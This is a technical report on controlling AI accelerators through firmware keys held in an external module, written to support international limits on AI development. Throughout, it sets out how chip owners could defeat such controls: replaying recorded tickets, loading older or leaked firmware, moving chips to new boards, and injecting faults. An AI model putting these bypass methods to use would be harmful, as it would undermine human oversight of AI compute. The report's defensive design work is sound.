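# Controlling AI Accelerators Through Firmware Keys Held in an External Module

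## What does it mean to control a chip through its firmware?

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Like almost every modern chip, an accelerator cannot do useful work until small processors inside it have loaded firmware, the low-level code that sets up and manages the hardware. Manufacturers commonly build these processors to run only firmware that the manufacturer has digitally signed.

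The same feature could serve an agreement between governments to limit AI development. The parties could attach a separate device, the module, to each accelerator to hold keys on behalf of them all. If the accelerator could not start without something that only the module can supply, the parties would have some control over whether the chip runs.

### What firmware does

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes firmware as the code responsible for a device's lower-level functioning, and notes that several components of an accelerator typically run their own firmware. An NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processor cores for this work. Some of these cores make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver (the program on the host computer that operates the GPU) and can access everything in the chip, including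 the memory controllers.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* lists four main tasks for the first firmware to run on one generation of NVIDIA chips. The firmware programs the memory controller's timings, brings up the power supplies in the right order, configures the clocks and sets up thermal management. Most of the GPU is unusable until this work finishes, and the driver has to wait for a signal that it is done. The sequence runs after every reset and whenever the chip wakes from suspension.

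A chip is of little use without firmware, partly because firmware sets up its memory. An AI model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, sit in memory chips next to the processor. An H100, NVIDIA's widely used data-centre GPU, moves about three terabytes a second between the two. If the memory timings are wrong or missing, the arithmetic units are intact but have no data to multiply. After the basic set-up, further firmware receives the work that the driver sends.

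NVIDIA's customers have already experienced this dependence. In 2014, an NVIDIA engineer told the developers of Nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA's GPUs, that from the Maxwell chip generation onwards, only firmware signed by NVIDIA could use certain functions, and that he expected the list of these functions to grow (Ritger, 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*). Until then, the Nouveau developers had worked out the start-up steps by reverse engineering and generated them on their own, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*. From Maxwell on, they needed NVIDIA's signed files to switch on hardware acceleration.

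Three years later the restriction still held. Larabel (2017), in *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst*, reported that new open-source code for changing the clock speed of Maxwell cards was of limited use because NVIDIA had not released the signed power-management firmware. The code suited only machines in which the GPU did not control its own fans. A signature check in one small processor therefore kept skilled programmers from fully using cards they owned. A government with a hardware laboratory would be a harder test of such a check than these driver developers were.

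### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the digest. SHA2-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, which allows about 10^77 different digests. Anyone can compute a file's digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest as a given file. Someone who knows the right digest can therefore check whether a copy of the firmware is exact, wherever the copy came from.

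A digest does not show who vouches for the file. A digital signature does, by means of a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely, since nobody can feasibly work out the first from the second. To sign a firmware image *m* with the hash function H, the signer computes

*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

and ships *m* and *s* together. The recipient has some image *m′*, which may or may not be the original, and computes

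Verify(public key, H(*m′*), *s*).

The result is "valid" only if *m′* matches what the signer signed and the signer used the private key that belongs to that public key.

Encryption makes firmware unreadable to anyone without the decryption key, a property called confidentiality. It does not by itself prove who produced the firmware. That proof, called authenticity, comes from a signature, which alone leaves the image open for anyone to read and copy. A manufacturer can both sign and encrypt the same file.

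The distinction between signing and encrypting firmware matters for a module that holds keys, because the two protections fail in different ways. A thief gains little from stealing a signed image, because the chip would have run it anyway and any change to it invalidates the signature. A scheme that depends on keeping firmware secret can fail after one leak. Petrie and Aarne consider a protective enclosure around the accelerator that loses its key when someone tampers with it, so that the chip can no longer decrypt the firmware it needs. They doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary, because one readable copy would unlock every device and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Their objection applies only if the chips will run the readable copy, so a scheme built on encryption still needs a rule about which firmware the chip accepts.

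### A start-up in three stages

Firmware images often carry a public key along with the signature, but a chip cannot rely on that key alone to verify the image. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* explains that an attacker can easily sign an image with their own key and include the matching public key. The chip therefore has to check the included key against keys it already contains, stored where nobody can replace them.

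Two parts of a chip offer such a place. One is the boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon so that nobody can change it later. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, an iPhone's boot ROM contains Apple's root public key, and the phone trusts this code implicitly because no earlier code runs that could check it. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

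A chip can also store permanent data in fuses, which are on-chip bits that the manufacturer or a later owner can set once and nobody can reset. In one type, the antifuse, a high voltage permanently joins two unconnected points. Every chip made from the same production masks has the same boot ROM, but fuses are set afterwards on each chip. That makes them suitable for storing public keys, a serial number, and a counter of the oldest firmware version that the chip will accept.

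One example is OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes a start-up process with three stages under two authorities: the "Silicon Creator", who set up the chip at manufacture, and the "Silicon Owner", who has it now.

1. The boot ROM starts. At this point the hardware permits no other code to run. The boot ROM finds the second stage in rewritable memory and looks up the creator's public keys in the fuses. It then computes a SHA2-256 digest of the second stage and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the boot ROM makes the second stage executable and jumps to it.
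2. The second stage, which only the creator can sign, repeats the procedure on the third, this time with the owner's public keys.
3. The third stage is the owner's own code. It can go on to check whatever comes after it.

Engineers call this arrangement secure boot and its sequence of checks a chain of trust. If an intruder changes one byte of the third stage, that stage's digest changes, the signature no longer matches, and the device does not boot. Signing the altered code with a new key also fails, because that key is not among the owner's keys. The intruder might instead replace the second stage with a version that skips the check on the third, but the boot ROM checks the second stage, and the intruder does not have the creator's private key to sign the replacement. Nobody can rewrite the boot ROM itself. Any mistake in it is therefore permanent, so OpenTitan's designers keep it as simple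 as possible.

In OpenTitan's design, the signed digest covers the code and, if the signer chooses, facts about the device such as its identity number. By including that number, a signer can approve an image for a single chip, and the same file with the same signature will fail on any other chip.

### An owner who may be the attacker

In normal use, these protections serve the owner. OpenTitan's basic guarantee is that no unauthorised code runs before start-up reaches the owner's code, and someone who acquires a used device has to trust its creator but none of its previous owners. The assumed attacker is an outsider who has put malicious code into the rewritable memory.

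O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip security has historically protected users, whereas under an arms-control arrangement the users themselves could be the attackers. Owners already have physical access to the chips, so they can rewrite the flash (the memory chip on the board that stores firmware), unplug the module, control the power supply, take a few chips apart to learn how they work, and spend years on the attack.

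How much the protection must withstand depends on what the owner will risk. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale of three settings from earlier work. In the lowest, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In the second, covert attackers have substantial resources but still don't want to be caught. In the third, open attackers will spend very heavily and do not care who notices. Petrie and Aarne apply a similar division to treaties. If the hardware only has to verify past conduct, they expect a cheating state to act covertly, since open refusal would make verification pointless. If the hardware also has to enforce future conduct, a state may break the treaty openly and put thousands of technical experts to work on its own accelerators.

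*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories, assumes that a capable state can mount operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. The standard is concerned with spies and saboteurs who must first reach the hardware, whereas a chip's owner already has it. The draft also notes that makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

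Petrie and Aarne point out that someone stealing secret data may need to defeat only one device, while someone evading a licensing rule may have to defeat thousands or millions. A laborious attack on a single chip, with expensive equipment and some risk of destroying it, can therefore leave an agreement largely intact. A single file that works on every chip would undermine the agreement, so cheap software attacks that bypass the module deserve as much attention as laboratory attacks.

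### Four parties

Besides the owner, three parties affect whether the module's keys give effective control. The manufacturer writes the firmware and holds the vendor key, the private key that signs it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, warns that someone who stole this key, or an employee of the manufacturer, could make modified firmware look legitimate. The manufacturer's government may be able to order the manufacturer to sign firmware, or place its own people there. Petrie and Aarne add that a state that helps design or produce the hardware could plant subtle flaws in it. The treaty partners, the other states in the agreement, trust the module, perhaps because they helped design it or have inspected samples, but they do not run the data centre and did not make the accelerator.

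It matters a great deal which of these parties are on the same side. Suppose that under an agreement between the United States and China, the Chinese government relies on the module to restrain an American laboratory that owns NVIDIA chips. The owner, the manufacturer and the manufacturer's government are then all American, and the company that signs the chip's firmware is under the authority of the state that the agreement is supposed to bind. If the same chips are in a Chinese data centre, the manufacturer is on the side of the treaty partner, so the owner will find it much harder to get help with a bypass. But the owner will worry, as Petrie and Aarne also do, that a foreign state could build in a hidden means of sabotaging the accelerators. A module acceptable to both sides has to address both the risk of a bypass and the risk of sabotage.

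### The idea in existing proposals

Most proposals for hardware-enabled guarantees, in which the chip itself supplies evidence about its use or limits that use, involve firmware. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, centres on a "cryptographically certified firmware layer" that would check computations against rules from a multilateral process. A separate secure processor would make the checks, and several parties would jointly sign its updates. The memo requires that any technically viable way round the check, even highly sophisticated tampering, leave the device permanently inoperable.

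Petrie and Aarne develop the idea and compare places to put the checking hardware. They estimate that if manufacturers built it into the accelerator, the new chips would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. A device added to existing accelerators could be in use sooner, but an attacker could more easily separate it from the accelerator. Firmware changes are among the fastest options, but they can rely only on the security the chips already have.

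Petrie's earlier design relies on firmware alone. The chip stops computing unless it has a signed licence from a regulator. He thought such a system might be ready within a year for chips with common security features. The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware image, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. Whoever can sign firmware can therefore replace the regulator's key or leave out the licence check.

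The same difficulty applies to a module that holds a key. The chip depends on the module only if every route from power-on to useful work requires something that only the module can provide. Protecting the key inside the module is not enough. Suppose that new firmware needs the module's signature, but the chip will still run last year's version, which carries only the manufacturer's signature. The owner can then unplug the module, load the old version and keep using the chip without ever extracting the key.

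## How can an external module hold the keys to boot?

An external module can take part in an accelerator's start-up in three main ways. It can check the firmware before the accelerator runs it (a checker), sign a permission the accelerator must verify (a signer), or supply the key to decrypt the firmware (a decryptor).

In each case, the manufacturer still signs the firmware with the vendor key, and the accelerator's boot ROM still verifies that signature. The module adds another condition, set by the parties to the agreement. Whether an owner with physical access to the whole board can bypass that condition depends mostly on what the accelerator chip itself contains.

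### The checker

Many chips read their firmware from flash over a few wires called the SPI bus. The external module sits on those wires, so everything the accelerator reads from flash passes through it. The module also controls the accelerator's reset line, an input that keeps the chip from starting while the signal is on. The parties keep the private key they use to sign approved images, the module holds the matching public key, and the accelerator holds only what its manufacturer gave it.

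1. Power comes on. The module keeps the accelerator in reset and blocks its access to the flash.
2. The module starts its own processor from its own boot ROM, which verifies the module's firmware.
3. The module reads the accelerator's image *m* from the flash, computes H(*m*) and verifies the parties' signature with their public key.
4. If the signature is valid, the module opens the path to the flash and releases the accelerator from reset. Otherwise the accelerator stays in reset.
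5. The accelerator's boot ROM loads *m* and verifies the manufacturer's signature, just as it would on a board without a module.

Google designed the Titan security chip and fits it to servers, network equipment and other devices in its data centres. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, Titan holds the main processor in reset while testing its own memory and verifying its own firmware. It then verifies the main processor's firmware and blocks access to the flash until it has finished. The main processor can be a server's CPU, a management controller or a machine-learning accelerator. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes the company's counterpart, Cerberus, which authenticates firmware against a list of authorised versions.

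A module's control over boot depends partly on where it is wired. McCune and Altherr (2017), in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, contrast Titan with the Trusted Platform Module, a standard security chip that usually sits to one side of the start-up path. The board can run without using that chip until it needs a secret stored there. Titan is on the only route to the start-up code and can put the board back into reset at any time.

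The SPI bus was not designed for a device in the middle, so Google's engineers ran it more slowly than usual, and start-up took longer. Peripherals such as network cards also have to be ready when the server checks which devices are attached. The engineers met that deadline with little time to spare, and an accelerator on a plug-in card would have to meet it too.

The board's design determines whether an accelerator can run without the module. If the reset signal stays on until a working module turns it off, the accelerator stays idle when the module is missing or unresponsive. Google's early boards could work with Titan absent, or present but not connected, because the engineers did not know whether it would be reliable enough. They later found removal useful because it also let buyers of open server designs fit their own security module. That makes sense when the module protects the buyer,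 but under an agreement it would let the owner fit a module that approves everything.

A stricter board does not solve the problem, because the accelerator has only two conditions for starting:

- the reset signal is off, and
- Verify(vendor public key, H(*m*), *s*) gives "valid".

Neither condition involves a key that belongs to the parties. An owner who mounts the chip on a different board meets the first condition without the module, and the manufacturer met the second when it signed the firmware. The checker therefore restricts the board, not the chip. Moving large numbers of accelerators to new boards would take a factory-scale operation that inspectors might notice, but each chip moved would permanently escape the module's control. It would also run last year's firmware, which the module had blocked.

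Reports from the module are of limited help. Every Cerberus chip has a unique cryptographic identity and sends measurements of the firmware to a Microsoft service, which decides whether the server may join Microsoft's cloud. Google can compare a Titan chip's public key with its factory records. Treaty partners could ask for similar reports at intervals. The reports would show that a genuine module has power and what it found in the flash, but not that the accelerator is still beside it. Microsoft can also enforce the result by keeping a server off its own network, whereas a restricted accelerator is on a network run by the accelerator's owner.

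Google says that standard Trusted Platform Modules can be vulnerable to devices that an attacker inserts on their connections, and that its newer Titan designs use integrated roots of trust to reduce this risk.

The checker's main advantage is that it needs nothing new inside the accelerator. Petrie notes that NVIDIA already fits a checking chip to H100 products, although that chip enforces NVIDIA's rules. McCune and Altherr also found that Titan could work alongside a processor maker's own start-up check, so an insider at only one of the two organisations could not defeat both checks. An agreement would have that benefit only while the module stays in place.

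### The signer

For the module to control the chip itself, the chip's boot ROM has to verify something that only the module can produce. When the module acts as a signer, this is a boot ticket, a signed permission for one chip to run one firmware image.

The module holds a private signing key that never leaves it. The accelerator's fuses hold the chip's identity number, a minimum-version counter known as the ratchet, and a digest of the matching public key. Storing a digest instead of the whole key saves fuses. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification by engineers from Microsoft, Google, Intel and other companies, requires at least 3,072 bits for RSA keys, a common type, and 384 bits for digests. At those sizes, the digest takes an eighth of the space.

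1. Power comes on. The boot ROM copies the image *m* and the module's public key from flash into the chip's internal memory, and computes *h* = H(*m*).
2. The boot ROM draws a random number *n*, the nonce, and sends *h*, the chip's identity number *ID* and *n* to the module.
3. The module looks for *h* in the parties' list of approved firmware and for *ID* in their list of permitted chips. If it finds both, it computes the ticket *t* = Sign(module private key, H(*h* ‖ *ID* ‖ *n* ‖ *v*)). Here *v* is the lowest firmware version that the parties still allow, and ‖ means joining the values end to end. The module returns *t* and *v*.
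4. The boot ROM computes the digest of the public key in its internal memory and compares it with the digest in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to verify *t*.
5. The boot ROM checks that the version of *m* is at least *v*, verifies the manufacturer's signature on *m*, erases *n* and starts the firmware.

In step 4 the boot ROM rebuilds the signed message from its own copies of *h*, *ID* and *n*, and takes only *v* from the reply. The ticket is therefore valid only if the module signed it for this image, this chip and this start-up. The copies have to be in internal memory because otherwise an owner could change the flash after the check but before the chip runs the code. The Open Compute Project gives the same reason for loading both the key and the image before checking either.

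If the module is absent or does not respond, no ticket arrives and the boot ROM never reaches the firmware. If the owner substitutes another module, its public key has the wrong digest and the boot ROM stops at step 4. Moving the chip to another board does not get around the check, because the fuses are on the chip. Petrie's licensing design was weaker here because it kept the regulator's key in ordinary firmware.

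The Open Compute Project's specification rules out checks that depend on a secret inside the device, and the signer complies. The fuses contain only public information, so an owner who takes one chip apart and reads them learns nothing that would help with another chip. The designers only need to prevent people from changing the fuses.

Because the chip is strictly tied to its module, a broken module would leave the owner unable to use a working accelerator. The specification recommends an arrangement that could remedy this, though its purpose there is to protect manufacturers' keys. The key anchored in the fuses signs only a list of other keys, which in turn sign the firmware, so the anchored key can stay offline most of the time.

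In a version adapted to an agreement, the fuses would hold a digest of a key that the parties own jointly. The parties would use this key to certify each module's own signing key, and each certificate would name the chips the module may serve. If a module breaks, the parties would certify a replacement. If someone extracts a module's key, only the chips named in its certificate are affected. The boot ROM also needs a way to reject withdrawn certificates, for example a certificate number that can only increase. To protect the joint key, the parties could adopt Petrie's suggestion for licences and require signatures from some fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds.

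### Replay and the nonce

Suppose the designers left out the nonce. The module would then compute

*t* = Sign(module private key, H(*h* ‖ *ID* ‖ *v*)).

The image and the chip are the same at every start, and the recorded reply always supplies the same *v*. The boot ROM would therefore rebuild an identical message each time, and a ticket that was valid once would stay valid. The owner would need the module only once. In what engineers call a replay, an ordinary memory chip could then send the recorded reply in the module's place for as long as the owner was willing to keep using that firmware version. The accelerator would keep starting even if the parties ordered the module to stop issuing tickets.

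The boot ROM draws a new nonce for each boot, *n*₁ on Monday and *n*₂ on Tuesday. Monday's ticket covers H(*h* ‖ *ID* ‖ *n*₁ ‖ *v*). On Tuesday the boot ROM computes H(*h* ‖ *ID* ‖ *n*₂ ‖ *v*), which is a different value, so Monday's signature fails.

The nonce must be long enough not to recur. Suppose it had only 32 bits, which gives about 4.3 billion values, and the owner restarted the chip every minute and recorded every ticket. In a little under two years, the owner would have a million tickets. Each further restart would then have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of repeating a recorded nonce, so the owner could expect a match roughly every three days. With 128 bits, the chance at each restart falls to about 3 in 10^33, which makes the recorded tickets useless. The nonces must also be truly random. If the generator starts from the same state whenever the power comes on, it will produce the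 same nonce, and an old ticket will work again.

Petrie's design uses a counter instead of random numbers. Each licence carries a number that must be higher than any the chip has used before, so the chip has to remember the highest number so far. If this record is kept in ordinary flash, an owner can copy the flash before using a licence, then write the copy back and reuse the licence. Signing the record does not help, because the old record also has a valid signature. Blown fuses cannot be reset, but Petrie guesses that an accelerator may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each start used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could restart daily for a little over three months.

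A nonce needs no permanent storage on the chip, but the signer has to reply to every request. Petrie proposes this method for chips without secure memory. The chip generates a request containing random data, and the owner forwards it to the regulator to sign. A module attached to the accelerator can reply immediately, even in a data centre with no outside network connection.

### The other fields in the ticket

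The signed message needs to include the chip's identity number, *ID*, even though two chips will almost never draw the same nonce. The owner controls the wires between the module and the accelerators, and could forward a request from an unapproved chip under the identity number of an approved one. Without *ID* in the signed message, the unapproved chip would accept the reply, and a single module could start a whole data centre. With *ID* included, the unapproved chip rebuilds the message with its own number, so the signature check fails.

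For this to work, the number has to be unchangeable, but it does not have to be secret. iPhones and iPads have a comparable 64-bit number, unique to each processor, which Apple does not treat as a secret. The module does not need proof of which chip sent the request either, because the reply is useless to every other chip. However, the ticket does not restrict the chip's location, so an approved accelerator could be in another building and send its requests to the module over a network.

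When a valid ticket arrives, the boot ROM can raise the ratchet to the minimum version *v* and refuse older images at every later start, however they reach the chip. This adds to the protection from the module, which will not sign for firmware that the parties have dropped from their list. None of the ticket's fields limits how long the accelerator runs, so an accelerator that stays on needs no second ticket.

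### Apple's tickets

Apple already issues similar tickets. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that a device about to install an update sends Apple's server a digest of each part of the new software, a nonce and the device's identity number. If the digests match a version that Apple currently allows to be installed, the server adds the identity number and signs the result. When the device starts, it checks that the signature comes from Apple and that the digest and identity number match what Apple signed. Software authorised for one device therefore will not work on another, and Apple can stop people from returning to an old version with known flaws by no longer signing it.

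Apple's scheme differs from the signer mainly in timing. Apple issues the ticket when a device installs software, and the device reuses that ticket at every start until the next installation. The nonce prevents someone from saving the server's reply and using it to tamper with the device later, but it does not make the device contact Apple at every start. Apple says only that updates require a connection. An accelerator that copied this scheme exactly would need its module once per firmware version. For it to need the module at every start, its boot ROM would have to generate a new nonce each time and refuse to continue without a reply.

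Apple both manufactures the devices and issues the tickets. In an agreement, different organisations hold those roles, and the accelerator must require both signatures. The Open Compute Project's specification requires devices that support two signers to enforce both signatures equally, with neither able to override the other.

### The decryptor

The decryptor withholds the firmware itself. The flash contains only an encrypted image, *c* = Enc(*K*, *m*), where *K* is the content key and *m* is the firmware, including the manufacturer's signature. Whoever prepares the image gives *K* to the module. The chip has its own secret key, and the parties have recorded the matching public key. Wrapping *K* for a chip means encrypting it so that only that chip's secret key can recover it. The simplest form of the protocol runs as follows.

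1. Power comes on. The boot ROM sends the chip's identity number to the module.
2. The module finds that chip's public key in the parties' records, wraps *K* with it and returns the result, *w*.
3. The boot ROM recovers *K* from *w* with the chip's secret key.
4. The boot ROM copies *c* into internal memory, decrypting it with *K* on the way.
5. The boot ROM verifies the manufacturer's signature on *m* and starts the firmware. When power goes off, the internal memory loses both *K* and *m*.

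The Open Compute Project's specification also puts decryption before the signature check and requires that decrypted firmware be accessible only from internal memory during these operations.

Without a module, the chip cannot read the file in flash. A replacement module that lacks *K* can only send a wrong key, which decrypts *c* to nonsense, so the signature check fails. A module that sends nothing has the same effect as a missing one.

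The signer can safely send a ticket to anyone, but the decryptor must check each public key against the parties' records before wrapping *K* with it. Otherwise, an owner could generate a key pair at home, submit the public key, and recover the content key. Google's method of giving Titan chips their identities shows how to build such records. During manufacture, each chip generates a secret with its own random number generator and burns it into its fuses without revealing it to the equipment around it. The chip then exports a unique public key derived from the secret, and Google stores that key in a registry.

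The same factory uses chips that need an outside key at every start. These special Titan chips, called Scribes, sign the identity records of new chips. A Scribe keeps its private signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so a Scribe removed from the secure room loses the key. Each time a Scribe powers on, it has to fetch a wrapped copy of the key from a Google service, and only that Scribe can unwrap it. A quorum of people set up the wrapped copy offline when Google registered the Scribe. The key is for signing records, not for the Scribe's firmware, and Google controls both the Scribe and the service. Still, the example shows that a company can run a production line on keys that arrive wrapped at every start.

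Encrypted firmware is also an established idea, although the key is usually already in the device. The Open Compute Project's specification makes encryption optional and describes encrypting flash with a key unique to each device, so the chip needs nothing from outside to decrypt its firmware. The firmware company AMI and Colorado State University have proposed a scheme closer to the decryptor, for servers in transit. The manufacturer would lock a server's start-up firmware after production, and only a root-of-trust chip could unlock it, during boot and after successful authentication. The proposal extends Cerberus and is meant to protect buyers from tampering during delivery.

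### When leaked firmware defeats the decryptor

Petrie and Aarne object to encrypted firmware because one leaked copy would unlock every device. The objection applies to this arrangement too. If 200 people could copy the file, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it during the life of an agreement, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 per cent. A sound design should therefore assume the firmware will leak. Whether a leak unlocks the accelerators depends on what else the boot ROM accepts.

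The worst case is a boot ROM that runs encrypted images but also accepts unencrypted ones, perhaps for testing or repair. The leaked file *m* contains a valid signature from the manufacturer, so writing it unencrypted to the flash of any accelerator of that type starts the accelerator without the module. Petrie and Aarne's objection then applies in full. The Open Compute Project's specification remedies this by fixing encryption permanently on or off in the hardware. The "on" setting has to cover the repair path too.

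Permanent encryption is not enough to secure the simple protocol above. Anyone can wrap a key with a chip's public key, and doing so does not identify the sender. An owner with the leaked firmware could encrypt it again with a key of their own and wrap that key for each chip. The boot ROM would decrypt the image correctly and find the manufacturer's genuine signature. Even without a leak, an owner could record *w* once and replay it in place of the module, because *w* is the same at every start.

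Designers can fix both faults by having the module sign *w* together with the identity number and a fresh nonce, and having the boot ROM verify this signature before it unwraps anything. Better still, the chip can create a new key pair at each start, prove with its permanent secret key that the new pair is its own, and receive *K* wrapped for the new pair. The new secret key disappears when the power goes off, so nobody can unwrap the recorded reply again, not even the same chip.

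Another design avoids signatures by giving each chip and the module a shared secret that both wraps and unwraps the content key, so an outsider without the secret cannot produce a valid *w*. This works if every chip has a different secret. If all chips of a type have the same one, a single extracted copy breaks the design, because its holder can recover *K* from any recorded reply and wrap keys for every accelerator of that type. Both kinds of secret exist in practice. Apple's glossary, for example, lists both a group ID common to every processor in a class and an ID unique to each processor.

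Giving each chip a different content key does nothing against the leak that Petrie and Aarne describe, because the encrypted files would all decrypt to the same *m*. Each chip instead needs its own permission to run *m*. Petrie and Aarne also mention that a scheme could encrypt an accelerator's tuned coefficients rather than its firmware. If those coefficients are unique to each chip, a leaked set would unlock only one accelerator, though an owner who obtained the tuning procedure could produce the other sets.

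A leak is therefore survivable if the boot ROM always decrypts, accepts only a key that the module has wrapped and signed for the current start, and relies on no secret shared by many chips. The owner could then read the firmware, but no accelerator would run it without the module. The leak would still let the owner study the firmware for flaws. It would also weaken the decryptor against fault injection, which means disturbing a chip physically so that it makes an error. If a fault made the boot ROM in a signer skip the ticket check, the chip could run the firmware already in its flash. A decryptor that uses a new key pair at each start would still lack usable firmware after such a fault, unless the owner supplied a leaked copy. After a leak, the decryptor therefore gives about as much protection as the signer.

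International agreements make secrecy especially hard to maintain. Petrie and Aarne want the checking hardware and its logic to be open to outside audit, so that each side can look for hidden means of surveillance or control. The treaty partners will probably want to see the accelerator's firmware for the same reason, and every additional government with a copy makes a leak more likely. The signer avoids this conflict because the chip will not run the firmware without a ticket, even if everyone can read it.

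### The arrangements compared

The decryptor column assumes the repaired version, in which the module signs each wrapped key for one start.

| | Checker | Signer | Decryptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the module holds | Parties' public key | Private signing key | Private signing key, content key and records of the chips' public keys |
| What the accelerator must hold | Nothing beyond the manufacturer's own check | Digest of the module's or parties' public key, identity number, random number generator | The same, and a secret key unique to the chip |
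| Module absent or silent | Board stays in reset, but the chip starts on another board | Chip does not start | Chip does not start |
| Module replaced by a false one | Chip runs anything the manufacturer signed, subject to its own version limits | Chip rejects the false key | Chip rejects the false key |
| Recorded reply | None to record, because the module controls only wires | Useless if the ticket has a nonce | Useless if each start has a new nonce or key pair |
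| Readable firmware leaks | No effect | No effect | Fatal if the chip also accepts unencrypted images; otherwise the owner can study it and one barrier is lost |
| Owner takes one chip apart | No key to find | Only public information | That chip's secret key, or every chip's if the secret is common |
| Closest precedent | Google's Titan, Microsoft's Cerberus | Apple's update tickets, issued at installation | Google's Scribes, which receive a working key and not a firmware key |

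## What must the accelerator's own die provide?

The die is the silicon that carries an accelerator's circuits. The checker adds nothing to the die, so it controls only the board. The signer and the decryptor can control the chip itself, but only if the die already contains certain functions. An agreement that covers accelerators already in data centres must therefore rely on the functions their designers included.

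### When a chip depends on its module

A chip depends on its module only if a rule that the owner cannot change enforces the dependence. The argument has five steps.

1. The owner controls everything outside the die, and so decides which bytes the boot ROM receives at start-up.
2. The boot ROM applies a fixed rule to those bytes, and the chip runs any image that satisfies the rule.
3. Suppose the rule is that the manufacturer has signed the image and that its version is no lower than the ratchet. Call the set of images that pass *A*.
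4. The demand for a module is then only a feature of some images in *A*. If *A* contains one image that starts the accelerator without a module, the owner can load that image.
5. The chip therefore depends on the module only while every usable image in *A* demands it.

For example, a manufacturer releases firmware versions 10 to 14 without a module check and adds the check in version 15. On a chip whose ratchet is at 10, *A* contains all six versions, and five of them work without the module. Raising the ratchet to 15 leaves only version 15, so the chip needs its module. Because the check is in replaceable code, the chip stops needing the module once its owner obtains a version 16 without the check, or a diagnostic image that the manufacturer signed for its repair staff.

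If the boot ROM itself requires a ticket from the module, the owner gains nothing by choosing another image, because every image needs a ticket.

A second party's key can end up in replaceable code, as in OpenTitan, where the second stage of the start-up process checks the owner's signature. The creator can replace this stage, called a "ROM extension", after manufacture by signing a new version, according to the documentation of Open Se Cura, an open-source hardware project. If the parties' key took the place of the owner's key, the creator could sign a second stage that ignored it. That would be a serious weakness if the creator were under the authority of the state that the agreement restrains.

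Petrie accepts this weakness in exchange for speed. He rates only two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection, and permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily modify. He rates attestation, duplicate usage meters and tamper protection as medium. His list doesn't include a place in the hardware for the regulator's key. That is reasonable if the regulator can rely on the manufacturer, but a module that must also be secure against the manufacturer needs more from the chip.

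### Eight requirements

The table lists what the die needs, what goes wrong without it, and whether anyone can add it to a finished chip. "Firmware" in the last column means an update that the manufacturer signs.

| Requirement | What fails without it | Remedy on a finished chip |
|---|---|---|
| An unchangeable first check that covers the parties' rule | The owner loads a manufacturer-signed image that lacks the rule | None, unless the boot ROM already supports a second key; otherwise a new chip |
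| The parties' public key, or its digest, in fuses | The owner substitutes a module with a different key | Spare fuses, if the boot ROM already reads them; a key in firmware is replaceable |
| A secret unique to the chip | The decryptor has no safe way to deliver a key, and the chip cannot prove its identity | Spare fuses can hold one, but only suitable hardware can hide it from later firmware |
| A random number source | The owner replays an old reply from the module | Firmware can use an existing source; a boot ROM without access to one needs a new chip or a fuse counter |
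| A ratchet | The owner returns to firmware from before the agreement | Firmware can raise an existing ratchet; otherwise a new chip |
| A locked debug state | The owner uses test functions to skip the check or read secrets | A fuse, if the designers provided one; otherwise a new chip |
| Refusal to start on failure | A missing module leads only to a warning, or to a start under the manufacturer's rules | A fuse setting, if the designers provided one; otherwise a new chip |
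| Coverage of every processor that can enable computation | The owner starts the chip through a processor that does not ask for the module | Firmware can cover processors that it starts itself; others need a new chip |

The signer needs only an identity number in place of the unique secret. Petrie points out that firmware could generate this number on a chip that lacks one, if the chip has secure permanent memory to store it. The ratchet is less important when the boot ROM requires a ticket for every image, but essential when firmware enforces that requirement.

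For coverage, every route from power-on to useful work must pass through at least one processor that requires the module. The GPU's many small processors do not each need a separate ticket. If only one processor can initialize the memory, for example, guarding that processor is enough. The designers must then show that no other processor, and no command from the host computer, can do the same job. This takes detailed knowledge of the chip, which outsiders rarely have.

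### Second keys in NVIDIA's and AMD's products

Several companies already make chips that check a key belonging to someone other than the manufacturer. NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries* describes how DRIVE, its computing platform for vehicles, does this for two pieces of firmware that NVIDIA supplies prebuilt. One is MB1, an early boot stage, and the other is the firmware for the processor that manages boot and power. Each carries an RSA signature from NVIDIA and another from the OEM, the company that builds a product around the chip, and the platform checks both.

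If the parties to an agreement held the OEM's key, neither they nor NVIDIA could produce a working MB1 alone. DRIVE also shows that wide coverage can require little overhead. Its checks extend to the firmware of auxiliary processors, and on the T264 chip one header can group up to eight OEM-signed files. The header records each file's digest, version, ratchet level and settings for optional decryption.

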